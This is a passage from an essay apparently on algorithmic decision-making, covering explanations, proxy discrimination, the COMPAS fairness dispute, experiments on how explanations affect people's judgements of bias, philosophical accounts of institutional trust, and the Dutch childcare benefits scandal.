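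Stewart also classified all the cases himself, and not always consistently. His definition of partial access includes having one's own risk score, yet he lists Loomis, who had his, as having no access. He also says that the Wisconsin court upheld the score because Loomis couldn't verify it, which is nearly the opposite of what it held. He counts three other losing cases as having access in his discussion but as having none in his case list, so the success rate without access is either 1 in 11 or 1 in 14. The gap remains large after these corrections, but there are too few cases to show how much an explanation improves the chance of success.

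The study is also poorly suited to testing what explanations are for. Vredenburgh worried about the other Kyles, who never complain because they don't know that anything went wrong, and such people don't appear in a collection of disputes. Stewart acknowledges that secret decisions may produce few lawsuits, and only 7 percent of his cases were mainly about secrecy. An explanation may prompt someone to look for evidence. CK had reason to go to court because the account she received made so little sense.

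He proposes letting people test the system themselves. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the version of the model that scored her, and see the results. In his example Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. The applicant chooses what to vary, which she can't do with a counterfactual explanation, and the employer doesn't have to reveal its formula.

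This would have helped Loomis, who wanted to know what the formula did with his answers, but it would have helped Sarah Wysocki less, because she would still have had to prove that her pupils' earlier scores were inflated. A company could program its model to behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with their engines, so Stewart would have regulators run surprise checks. He admits that many people would need professional help to think of the right changes to try, much as Vredenburgh thought they would need free experts to use an explanation.

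## Explanations and algorithmic bias

In Stewart's example, Maria's score on a hiring test rose when she changed the year she graduated. The test may not have recorded her age, but a graduation year is a good guide to it. A fact like this is called a proxy, and it lets a system treat people differently according to a characteristic it has no record of. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples: a postcode can stand in for race, the length of a credit history for age, and a university for sex.

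Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, occurs when a rule that mentions no such characteristic still puts one group at a disadvantage. The rule may be lawful if the decision-maker has a good enough reason for it. Both kinds of discrimination can occur through a proxy, such as attendance at a women's college. A lender that marks down graduates of these colleges because it wants fewer female borrowers is discriminating directly, but a model can learn to mark them down from old records without anyone intending it.

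### A pattern that no letter shows

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and the lender approves anyone who has worked for the past five years without a break. Sixty of the men qualify but only 40 of the women, because more of the women have taken time off to look after children. The women's approval rate is 40%, about 0.67 of the men's 60%. An American guideline, originally written for hiring, treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so this lender would fail it.

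The lender sends the same letter to all 100 people it refused, saying that they have had a break in employment within the past five years. The letter is true and states the rule the lender applied. Most people would find the reason sensible, since lenders want borrowers with steady incomes. If a refused woman changed the sex on her application and resubmitted it, she would still be refused.

She can't tell from her letter that 60 of the letters went to women and 40 to men. Comparing notes with friends wouldn't help much. With ten applicants of each sex, six approvals against four could easily be luck. With 100 of each, the same gap in approval rates would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Kyle Behm had the same difficulty. Even with a full account of his own rejection, he wouldn't have known whether the test turned away other people with bipolar disorder unusually often.

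### Finding bias without explaining the model

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan extends her general doubts about the need for interpretability to cases of discrimination. As Buijsman summarises her argument, developers can identify a bias from the distribution of outcomes alone and reduce it without being able to explain the model. For example, they can give some past cases more weight in training, or penalise the model for approving one group less often, and then count the approvals again.

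The employment example supports her argument. A regulator with a list of the 200 applicants, their sex and the results would quickly find the gap, but might never find it by reading only the letters.

This method requires data on who belongs to which group, and European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment that took effect in July 2026 extends this permission to AI models and systems more widely. Organisations must consider synthetic or less sensitive data first, process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, control access to it and delete it promptly. The amendment does not require anyone to do this kind of testing.

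### What the outcomes leave out

Four lenders could each approve 60 men and 40 women for different reasons, and each would have something different to fix.

| Why the lender approves fewer women | What it could change |
|---|---|
| The model marks women down for being women | Stop the model using sex |
| The model marks down graduates of women's colleges | Stop it using the college |
| Staff recorded women's late payments more strictly than men's | Correct the records and retrain the model |
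| The rule penalises career breaks, which more women have had | Check whether breaks predict default, and look for a better rule |

A lender that knew only the totals might give women a lower pass mark. But Goyal and colleagues note that American law forbids lenders from considering sex when deciding on loans. Removing sex from the inputs would help only the first lender in the table.

The totals also don't show whether a gap is justified. If people who have taken career breaks repay as reliably as anyone else, the five-year rule has no good defence. If they default more often, the lender has a partial defence, though a rule based on current income might predict repayment just as well and exclude fewer women. Nobody can make that comparison without knowing the rule.

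Some of the explanation lies outside the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that understanding a model's outputs in morally significant areas may require a socio-structural explanation, which appeals to how society is organised. In the example, such an explanation would include how families and employers divide paid work from childcare. The causes can also vary within a group. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) presents a method that searches for the subgroups in which a disparity arises and the factors behind it. The method usually found a different factor when it looked within subgroups.

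Krishnan could accept all this and still deny that the lender needs explanatory software. The lender can check its repayment records to see whether career breaks predict default, and rerun applications with a different college to see whether the college matters. Buijsman agrees that people can diagnose some faults from patterns in a system's outputs, as when Tesla's software mistook the moon for a traffic light, but he expects many faults to be subtler. So people need to know why a disparity arises, but they may learn more from an investigation than from the explanations lenders send to applicants.

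### Rules that people can read but not judge

An investigator who finds the rule must still judge it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two obstacles that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work through them. A model is nonintuitive if people can see which facts it relies on but can't tell a sensible story about why those facts matter. In a hypothetical example of the second obstacle, borrowed from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, marketers choose which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast.

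If a model is inscrutable, people need a usable description of its rules, which most explanatory methods and credit laws try to provide. But if it is nonintuitive, they need to know why the rules are what they are. Insisting on causes instead of correlations wouldn't guarantee an intuitive answer, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as complicated and surprising.

A short scorecard might take ten points off applicants who attended Bryn Mawr College. Anyone can follow the calculation. A reader who knows that Bryn Mawr is a women's college will suspect discrimination, but one who doesn't may find the rule puzzling or assume that the college is academically weak.

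Selbst and Barocas say that people usually rely on intuition to judge a rule once it has been described to them. Intuition can pick out obviously good and obviously bad rules. It helps least with real patterns that nobody would have thought of, which are the ones that make machine learning most valuable. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under, so that others can judge whether the developers took enough care.

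People can also accept a rule too quickly because it seems intuitive. The five-year employment rule is easy to understand and seems reasonable, so a reader has little reason to question it. Documentation would reveal the problem only if it included approval rates for men and women.

### The COMPAS dispute

People who know exactly what a system does can still disagree about whether it is fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as it did white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

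ProPublica asked for equal error rates, meaning that people who behave alike should be equally likely to get the wrong rating, whatever their group. Northpointe defended calibration, meaning that people with the same rating should be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. A system that rates 100 people in each of two groups as high or low risk shows how these standards conflict.

| | Group A | Group B |
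|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75 people, of whom 45 reoffend (60%) | 25 people, of whom 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 25 people, of whom 5 reoffend (20%) | 75 people, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| Rated high risk among those who don't reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Rated low risk among those who do reoffend | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The system is perfectly calibrated, yet people in group A who would not reoffend are more than four times as likely to get a high rating. The conflict follows from an equation that holds for any such system:

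*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *FNR*)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, and *v* is the share of those rated high risk who reoffend. *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. In the example, *v* is 0.6 for both groups, but *p* is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. When two groups have the same *v* but different values of *p*, at least one of the error rates must differ, unless everyone rated high risk reoffends. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that standards of this kind generally can't all hold at once.

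A judge has reason to want calibration, because otherwise a high rating would mean different things for different defendants. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care more about false positives. The data may also be unfair, since court records show whom the police arrested, and the police may watch one group more closely. Even with the formula he asked for, Eric Loomis would still have had to argue about which standard the court should apply.

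*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness measures, many of them incompatible, and describes choosing between them as a value judgement. An explanation of how a model works can inform that judgement, but someone with authority over the system has to make and defend it.

### Whether explanations help people notice bias

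Goyal and colleagues ran an experiment in which 350 people judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw ten applications with a model's predictions. The predictions favoured 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, the same rates as in the employment example. Some participants saw each applicant's sex, which the model used directly. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model penalised women's colleges. Some also saw a chart of how much each fact had counted towards the prediction.

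The charts helped people notice the unfairness when the model used applicants' sex, but not when it used their university. In both cases, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who didn't. Their accuracy went up, but this is weak evidence in the charts' favour, because the researchers had built the data so that women were more likely to repay late. Agreeing with the model's bias therefore often counted as correct.

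The participants' comments suggest that this happened because the charts gave some of them a reason to accept the bias. Participants relied on their own opinions of the colleges when they had no charts, but when they had charts, some wrote that graduates of women's colleges hadn't gone to a good college.

The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths test, and showed some of them which colleges were linked to women. Participants who had both the charts and this information approved more women than before. In the university version, their decisions became fairer overall, while their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But their decisions were no fairer than those of people who had received neither charts nor warnings. One participant was not persuaded, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

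In all versions, people working with the model made fairer decisions than the model alone, but adding explanations reduced this improvement.

An explanation could describe the bias itself instead of one applicant's score. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who made imaginary parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against one racial group. The difference between each person's accuracy for Black and for white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when people worked alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts as well.

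This large apparent improvement may be due to the unequal number of decisions. People made 8 alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60 percent of the time for both races would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but their results are close to what an unbiased group would have produced. The recommendations and charts were also simulated, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to a real system.

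Verheyden and colleagues gave 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing how often a job-matching system suggested vacancies to different groups. Each participant chose a characteristic, such as age, and looked for the group that fared worst. Forty-two of the 70 named that group correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by naming the characteristic instead of the group.

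Participants who spent longer on the task did better, but a better understanding of the fairness measures made no such difference. The typical participant scored only 43 percent on a test of understanding after using the dashboard. This fits Krishnan's argument, because people could find a disparity without understanding much about the system or even the measures. The results also fit the reply to her, because only ten participants used the page designed for the question when asked what might have caused the disparity, and the researchers doubt that people with so little understanding could make harder decisions, such as choosing between measures.

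### Explanations that make decisions seem fair

An explanation may benefit a decision-maker even if it doesn't help anyone detect bias. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair when they received clear, individual reasons for it, whether a person or a machine made it. That response is reasonable if the reasons are good. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a study by Lünich and Keller in which students considered equally biased decisions fairer when they were explained with a simple decision tree than with a more complex model.

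Goyal and colleagues cite work by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that mentioned race or sex made people see a system as less fair and overrule it more often, sometimes when doing so made the outcome less fair. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions, and the effect lasted after the model and its explanations were removed.

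These results suggest that people judge fairness largely by whether an explanation contains something suspicious. The 60 women with career breaks would find nothing suspicious in their letters, so the letters might make them trust the lender more, even though they had reason to challenge it.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Explanations can also be less accurate for some people than for others. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five small language models. Some of the texts came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". The researchers measured how faithful each explanation was to the model, how simple it was, and how much it changed when the text changed slightly.

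Across 5,040 combinations of model, method, measure, dataset and training run, 72.4 percent showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts. In 54.8 percent, the difference also passed a common threshold for a small effect. Large differences remained in models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs, so biased training data can't be the whole cause.

Whether the explanations were worse for women or men depended on the model and the measure. In many of the tests, the model's task was to identify the gender of a sentence, which makes gender matter far more than it would in most loan decisions. The differences were less frequent on text versions of COMPAS records, but the usual faithfulness tests still found them in 63 percent of runs.

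*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) found that a more accurate classifier still had explanations of uneven quality across demographic groups. The gap narrowed when developers trained the model to hide demographic information and to match reasons that people had given. But the study measured how well explanations matched people's reasons, and an explanation can do that without accurately reflecting how the model made its prediction.

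Language models may also explain the same decision differently to different people. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain identical decisions about people whose names or other details suggested different groups. The paired explanations differed by an average of 30 words, and also in tone and complexity. But Veldanda tested only whether the typical difference was greater than zero, which would be true of almost any two texts. A better test would compare these differences with those between explanations for two names from the same group.

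Explanations that are less faithful for some groups can hide discrimination from people who use them to look for it. If a lender's attributions are faithful for men but often omit the college when the applicant is a woman, an auditor reading them would miss the proxy in the cases where it did harm. Dhaini and colleagues recommend checking the quality of explanations separately for each group, which a lender could do with the same records it needs to compare approval rates.

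## Explanations and trust in institutions

A letter that makes a biased lender seem fair will probably lead people to trust the lender mistakenly. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks public debate about how to increase trust overlooks such mistakes. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says she would aim for more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy. Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of whoever might be trusted, so either can exist without the other. O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives examples of both cases. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff, who stole their money, and some parents distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which left their children at risk of measles.

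The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, where the trusted person is trustworthy. A borrower who receives a detailed and plausible letter may be justified in trusting a lender that doesn't deserve it.

Trust is also hard to measure. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) points out that people tell pollsters they distrust companies and professions whose services they use every day. Their behaviour is better evidence than their answers when they could easily go elsewhere, but it reveals little about their trust when they have no alternative, as with a tax office.

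### Trusting an institution

Many philosophers follow Annette Baier in thinking that people can be betrayed only by what they trust, not by what they merely rely on. Someone who relies on an alarm clock, for example, may be disappointed when it fails to ring, but hasn't been betrayed. Katherine Hawley doubted that this distinction makes sense for organisations. If she was right, people should want banks and benefit offices to be reliable, and keep their trust for the individuals who work there.

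Bennett (2023) disagrees in *Trusting groups*. He thinks that to trust someone is to be confident that they will act because of a commitment. A corrupt politician may rely on an anti-corruption office to be incompetent, but he doesn't trust it. Someone who trusts the office expects it to investigate corruption because it is committed to doing so. Trust in the office isn't just trust in its staff, since honest and capable people can work in an organisation too dysfunctional to keep its promises. Pouryousefi and Tallant also defend trust in groups, and Bennett reports that they cite evidence of people's anger at British banks, as opposed to individual bankers.

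Bennett holds that an organisation can be trusted only if it can take on commitments, act on them and respond to reasons that other people offer. The last condition matters most for explanation. Someone who merely relies on a scoring model needs to know how often it is wrong, but someone deciding whether to trust the institution that uses it also needs to know whether anyone there would change a decision that she proved mistaken. The panel that heard Sarah Wysocki's appeal refused to consider her evidence about the erasures, which was a reason to distrust the panel even if the scores were usually accurate.

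### Consent to uses that nobody can foresee

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a company will use people's data in ways that nobody can predict, their informed consent is incomplete unless the company assures them that they can trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is unique in helping to give that assurance.
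3. Therefore a right to an explanation afterwards uniquely helps to complete informed consent.

On the traditional view, a person consents on the basis of an explanation she has already received. This works for a simple operation, because the surgeon can describe it beforehand. A company that trains models on people's data often can't say in advance what the models will infer or how it will use the results. Medicine has a similar problem with tissue removed during surgery, because researchers may find a use for it years later. Kim and Routledge think patients should then be able to veto the new use, and conclude that consent is a continuing process. They compare asking for consent to making a promise. The company invites people to trust it with matters it can't yet describe, and so becomes answerable to them for what it does.

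They derive two rights from this. Someone whom a company has harmed or wronged has a right to a remedial explanation, which says what happened and why. Without one, she can't tell who should put things right, and a proper apology has to include one. Everyone else whose data the company uses has a right to an updating explanation on request. For example, websites ask visitors to prove they are human by picking out pictures of traffic lights, and the answers could help train military drones. A visitor who objects to that needs to know whether it has happened to decide whether to keep trusting the company.

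One of Kim and Routledge's cases shows why the first right would be inadequate by itself. In 2019 Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge treat this as discrimination, but New York's financial regulator later investigated the card and found no unlawful discrimination. If only people who have been wronged could demand an explanation, Hansson would have had to prove she had been wronged before learning how the lender set her limit. The updating right would let her ask without that proof.

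### A right or good business

Kim and Routledge accept that whether explanations are good for business is partly an empirical question, but they insist that the right to an explanation doesn't depend on the answer. The comparison with promises supports their view, because a promise binds people even when breaking it would benefit them.

A company might try to avoid the duty to explain by stating in its terms that it will never explain later uses of the data, so that it has given no assurance to break. Kim and Routledge could reply that agreement to such terms is too uninformed to permit those uses. A company that relies on consent would then have to either explain its later uses or forgo them, as a moral requirement and not just good business practice. But this applies only where consent is needed, and Kim and Routledge concede that the right loses much of its basis elsewhere. Their argument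 therefore fits advertisers and online platforms better than courts, tax offices and benefit agencies, which don't ask for consent. Vredenburgh's argument covers these institutions, which people can't avoid.

The second premise is also too strong. Kim and Routledge later describe readiness to explain as a fitting sign of commitment, "although perhaps not exhaustive". A company could also show commitment by letting outsiders inspect its records, or by making it easy for people to withdraw their data. If people have reason to doubt a company, they also have to take its explanation on trust unless they can check it.

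Kim and Routledge don't expect explanations to reform companies whose profits depend on surveillance and manipulation. They hope that users who learn what these companies do will adjust their trust, presumably downwards, and an explanation that had this effect would be successful.

### Being heard and given reasons

Since the 1970s, psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people care how a decision was made as well as whether it went their way. They accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they had a chance to put their case and the decision-maker gave them reasons. Tom Tyler and others have found that people are also more willing to obey the law and cooperate with authorities when they consider the authorities' procedures fair.

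Being heard can make a procedure seem fairer to people even when they can't influence the outcome. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and some gave none. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards thought it fairer than those who never spoke. One explanation is that people take a hearing as a sign of respect. Officials could also exploit the effect by holding hearings that have no bearing on their decisions.

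### Reasons from automated agencies

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether reasons have the same effect when a machine decides. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from public authorities about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. An official had signed half the letters, and the other half stated that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7. When a letter gave no reasons, they rated automated decisions about 0.6 points lower than human ones. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the ratings.

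| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria and why this applicant failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

Individual reasons helped the automated decisions more, and reduced the gap between human and automated decisions to about 0.2 points. In the daycare case, such a reason might be that the mother's chosen centres were full.

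The first row shows a less encouraging result. Citing the applicable regulations produced almost half the benefit of a proper individual reason when a human had decided, and about a quarter when a machine had, even though the citation explains nothing, because a public authority always has to follow the regulations. For human decisions about university admission, it did about as well as individual reasons.

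In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found something similar in policing. They built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations, and tested it on samples of 717 and 1,005 people. In the first experiment, explaining the procedure, the rationale or both increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to a government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

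Other results depend more on the setting. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) studied two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that explaining a decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. Some of this increase was in trust in the official involved, but the effects varied between the two cases. According to FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and confirmed that explanations helped, but found that access mattered too. Most research on how fair people consider automated decisions comes from Western democracies, as *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) notes, so the findings may not hold elsewhere.

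### More trust and better-placed trust

These experiments measure whether people trust a decision more, but most don't test whether that trust is justified. The participants in the German study judged invented letters to other people. They had no way to find out whether the daycare centres were really full, and the researchers didn't ask them to. A test of justified trust would need some agencies that decide well and others that decide badly. Good explanations would increase trust in the good agencies and reduce it in the bad ones.

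Explanations can do harm if they increase trust in wrong decisions as well as correct ones. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 30 of every 100 applicants, and 15 of those 30 appeal. The agency then starts sending polite, individual letters explaining its decisions, and only 9 of the 30 appeal. A survey would show that public trust had improved, even though fewer mistakes were being challenged.

Accurate information can also reduce trust. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some read about human officials, and others about AI that brought benefits such as greater efficiency. Three more groups each read about the same benefits and one drawback: that the state would become dependent on AI, that people couldn't fully contest its decisions, or that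 its workings were opaque.

Reading about the benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also made people feel less in control. Reading about any of the three drawbacks lowered trust below the level for human officials and raised the feeling of having lost control from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4. About two-thirds of the people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

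The comparison somewhat favors human officials, because nobody read about their drawbacks, and they can also be hard to understand or challenge. But if an agency's decisions really are hard to contest, people who learn this have good reason to trust it less. A government that treated the fall in trust as a communication problem might send more reassuring letters, when it ought to make appeals easier.

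### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents can receive childcare benefits in advance, and the tax authority settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to help choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier examples of correct and incorrect applications, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores by hand. Amnesty International later reported that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

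Besides using the model, the authority investigated whole childcare agencies, and in 2014 it stopped payments to hundreds of families because it suspected the agency they used. However a family came to its attention, the consequences could be ruinous. A parent who received €12,000 in a year and couldn't prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the full €12,000. Parents whom officials classed as fraudulent or grossly negligent could also lose the chance to repay in affordable instalments. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many had at most made a small mistake on a form.

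Parents often couldn't find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. They sent in papers and heard only that they had failed to show they were entitled to the money. When some obtained their files years later, officials had blacked out much of the text.

Different explanations would have helped at different times. If the first letter had said that the receipt for March was missing, a parent could have sent it before the debt grew. If the tax authority had disclosed that foreign citizenship raised an applicant's risk score, parents and their lawyers could have complained of discrimination while the model was still in use. It was 2020 before the Dutch data protection authority published its finding that this use of nationality was discriminatory. An ordinary explanation of a score might not have revealed the use of citizenship, since a list of the largest factors could have left it out.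 Someone would have had to ask what the model used, or compare how often it selected citizens and non-citizens.

Explanations would have helped less with the demand for full repayment, because parents and judges already knew about that rule. The country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. As with Robodebt, people needed not only to know the rule but also to challenge its justification.

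In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The prime minister's party still won the most seats in the March 2021 election, and he stayed in office. People's stated trust in the government fell steeply during 2021, but nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the scandal, because much else was happening, including the pandemic and months of failed coalition talks. The affected parents had stronger grounds for distrust, because in 2017 both the national ombudsman and one of the tax authority's own lawyers had recommended compensating families from the 2014 investigation, and the authority did not do so at the time. On Bennett's account, an institution that won't respond to reasons like these doesn't deserve trust, and a campaign to restore the parents' confidence would have addressed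 the wrong problem.

### When experts have to explain themselves

Some philosophers think demands for explanation can make institutions less trustworthy. O'Neill observes that people who know their words will become public may be less truthful, and that head teachers and employers write bland references for this reason. She also thinks that targets and league tables have distorted professional work. A school that needs good results has a reason to choose an easier exam, even if its pupils learn less.

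C. Thi Nguyen takes this argument further, arguing that experts often act on reasons that only people with their training can appreciate. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons that outsiders will accept, or stop doing anything they can't defend in those terms. An experienced social worker might worry about how a child goes quiet when one parent enters the room. If she has to defend every decision to people who have never done her job, she may learn to act only on what appears on a checklist. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption, but he thinks it can also cause these problems.

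The objection is strongest where professionals have real expertise to protect. The Dutch officials lacked the relevant expertise, because they didn't know why the model had selected a family. Even the social worker can usually tell the parents something about what worried her, and explain the rest to an experienced colleague. This is close to what O'Neill calls intelligent accountability, in which professionals answer to people with enough time and experience to judge their work.

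Explanations may also be too easy for institutions to produce. If even an empty sentence raises ratings of fairness, a fluent paragraph from a language model could raise them further, whether or not it describes how the decision was made. O'Neill regards deception as the real threat to trust, and secrecy as often harmless. By deception she means misleading people on purpose, so a lender that sends out false reasons in good faith is making an honest mistake. It can no longer claim this if it keeps sending the letters after its own tests have shown that many of them are wrong.

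### Audits, appeals and independent oversight

O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. Most loan applicants cannot check a lender's model, so they need indirect evidence. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* she says a system of accountability can give institutions an incentive to behave well and help non-experts judge them. She thinks many systems fail at one or both. Some reports are too complicated for the public to use, and simple rankings often rest on doubtful assumptions, for example that a top grade means the same in every subject.

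A random audit can do fairly well on both counts. Suppose inspectors re-examine 200 of an agency's decisions, chosen by lot, and find 24 mistakes. The agency's error rate is then probably between 8 and 17 percent, which anyone can understand and compare with next year's figure. Because the inspectors choose the cases, the result doesn't depend on who complained or how persuasive the agency's letters were. An applicant who thinks the agency got her case wrong still needs an appeal, and she needs the agency's reasons to base it on.

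The public must also be able to trust the auditors, and O'Neill sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians. Pamuk raises the same worry when she warns against handing power to technical experts. Auditors are easier to trust if they don't depend on the agency for their fees, and if they publish enough for other experts to repeat their work.

Independent oversight bodies also need the power to change what an institution does. The Dutch ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017 but could only make recommendations. The courts could have stopped the demands for full repayment, but for years they did not. The data protection authority could impose fines, but it fined the tax authority €2.75 million only in December 2021, almost a year after the government resigned.
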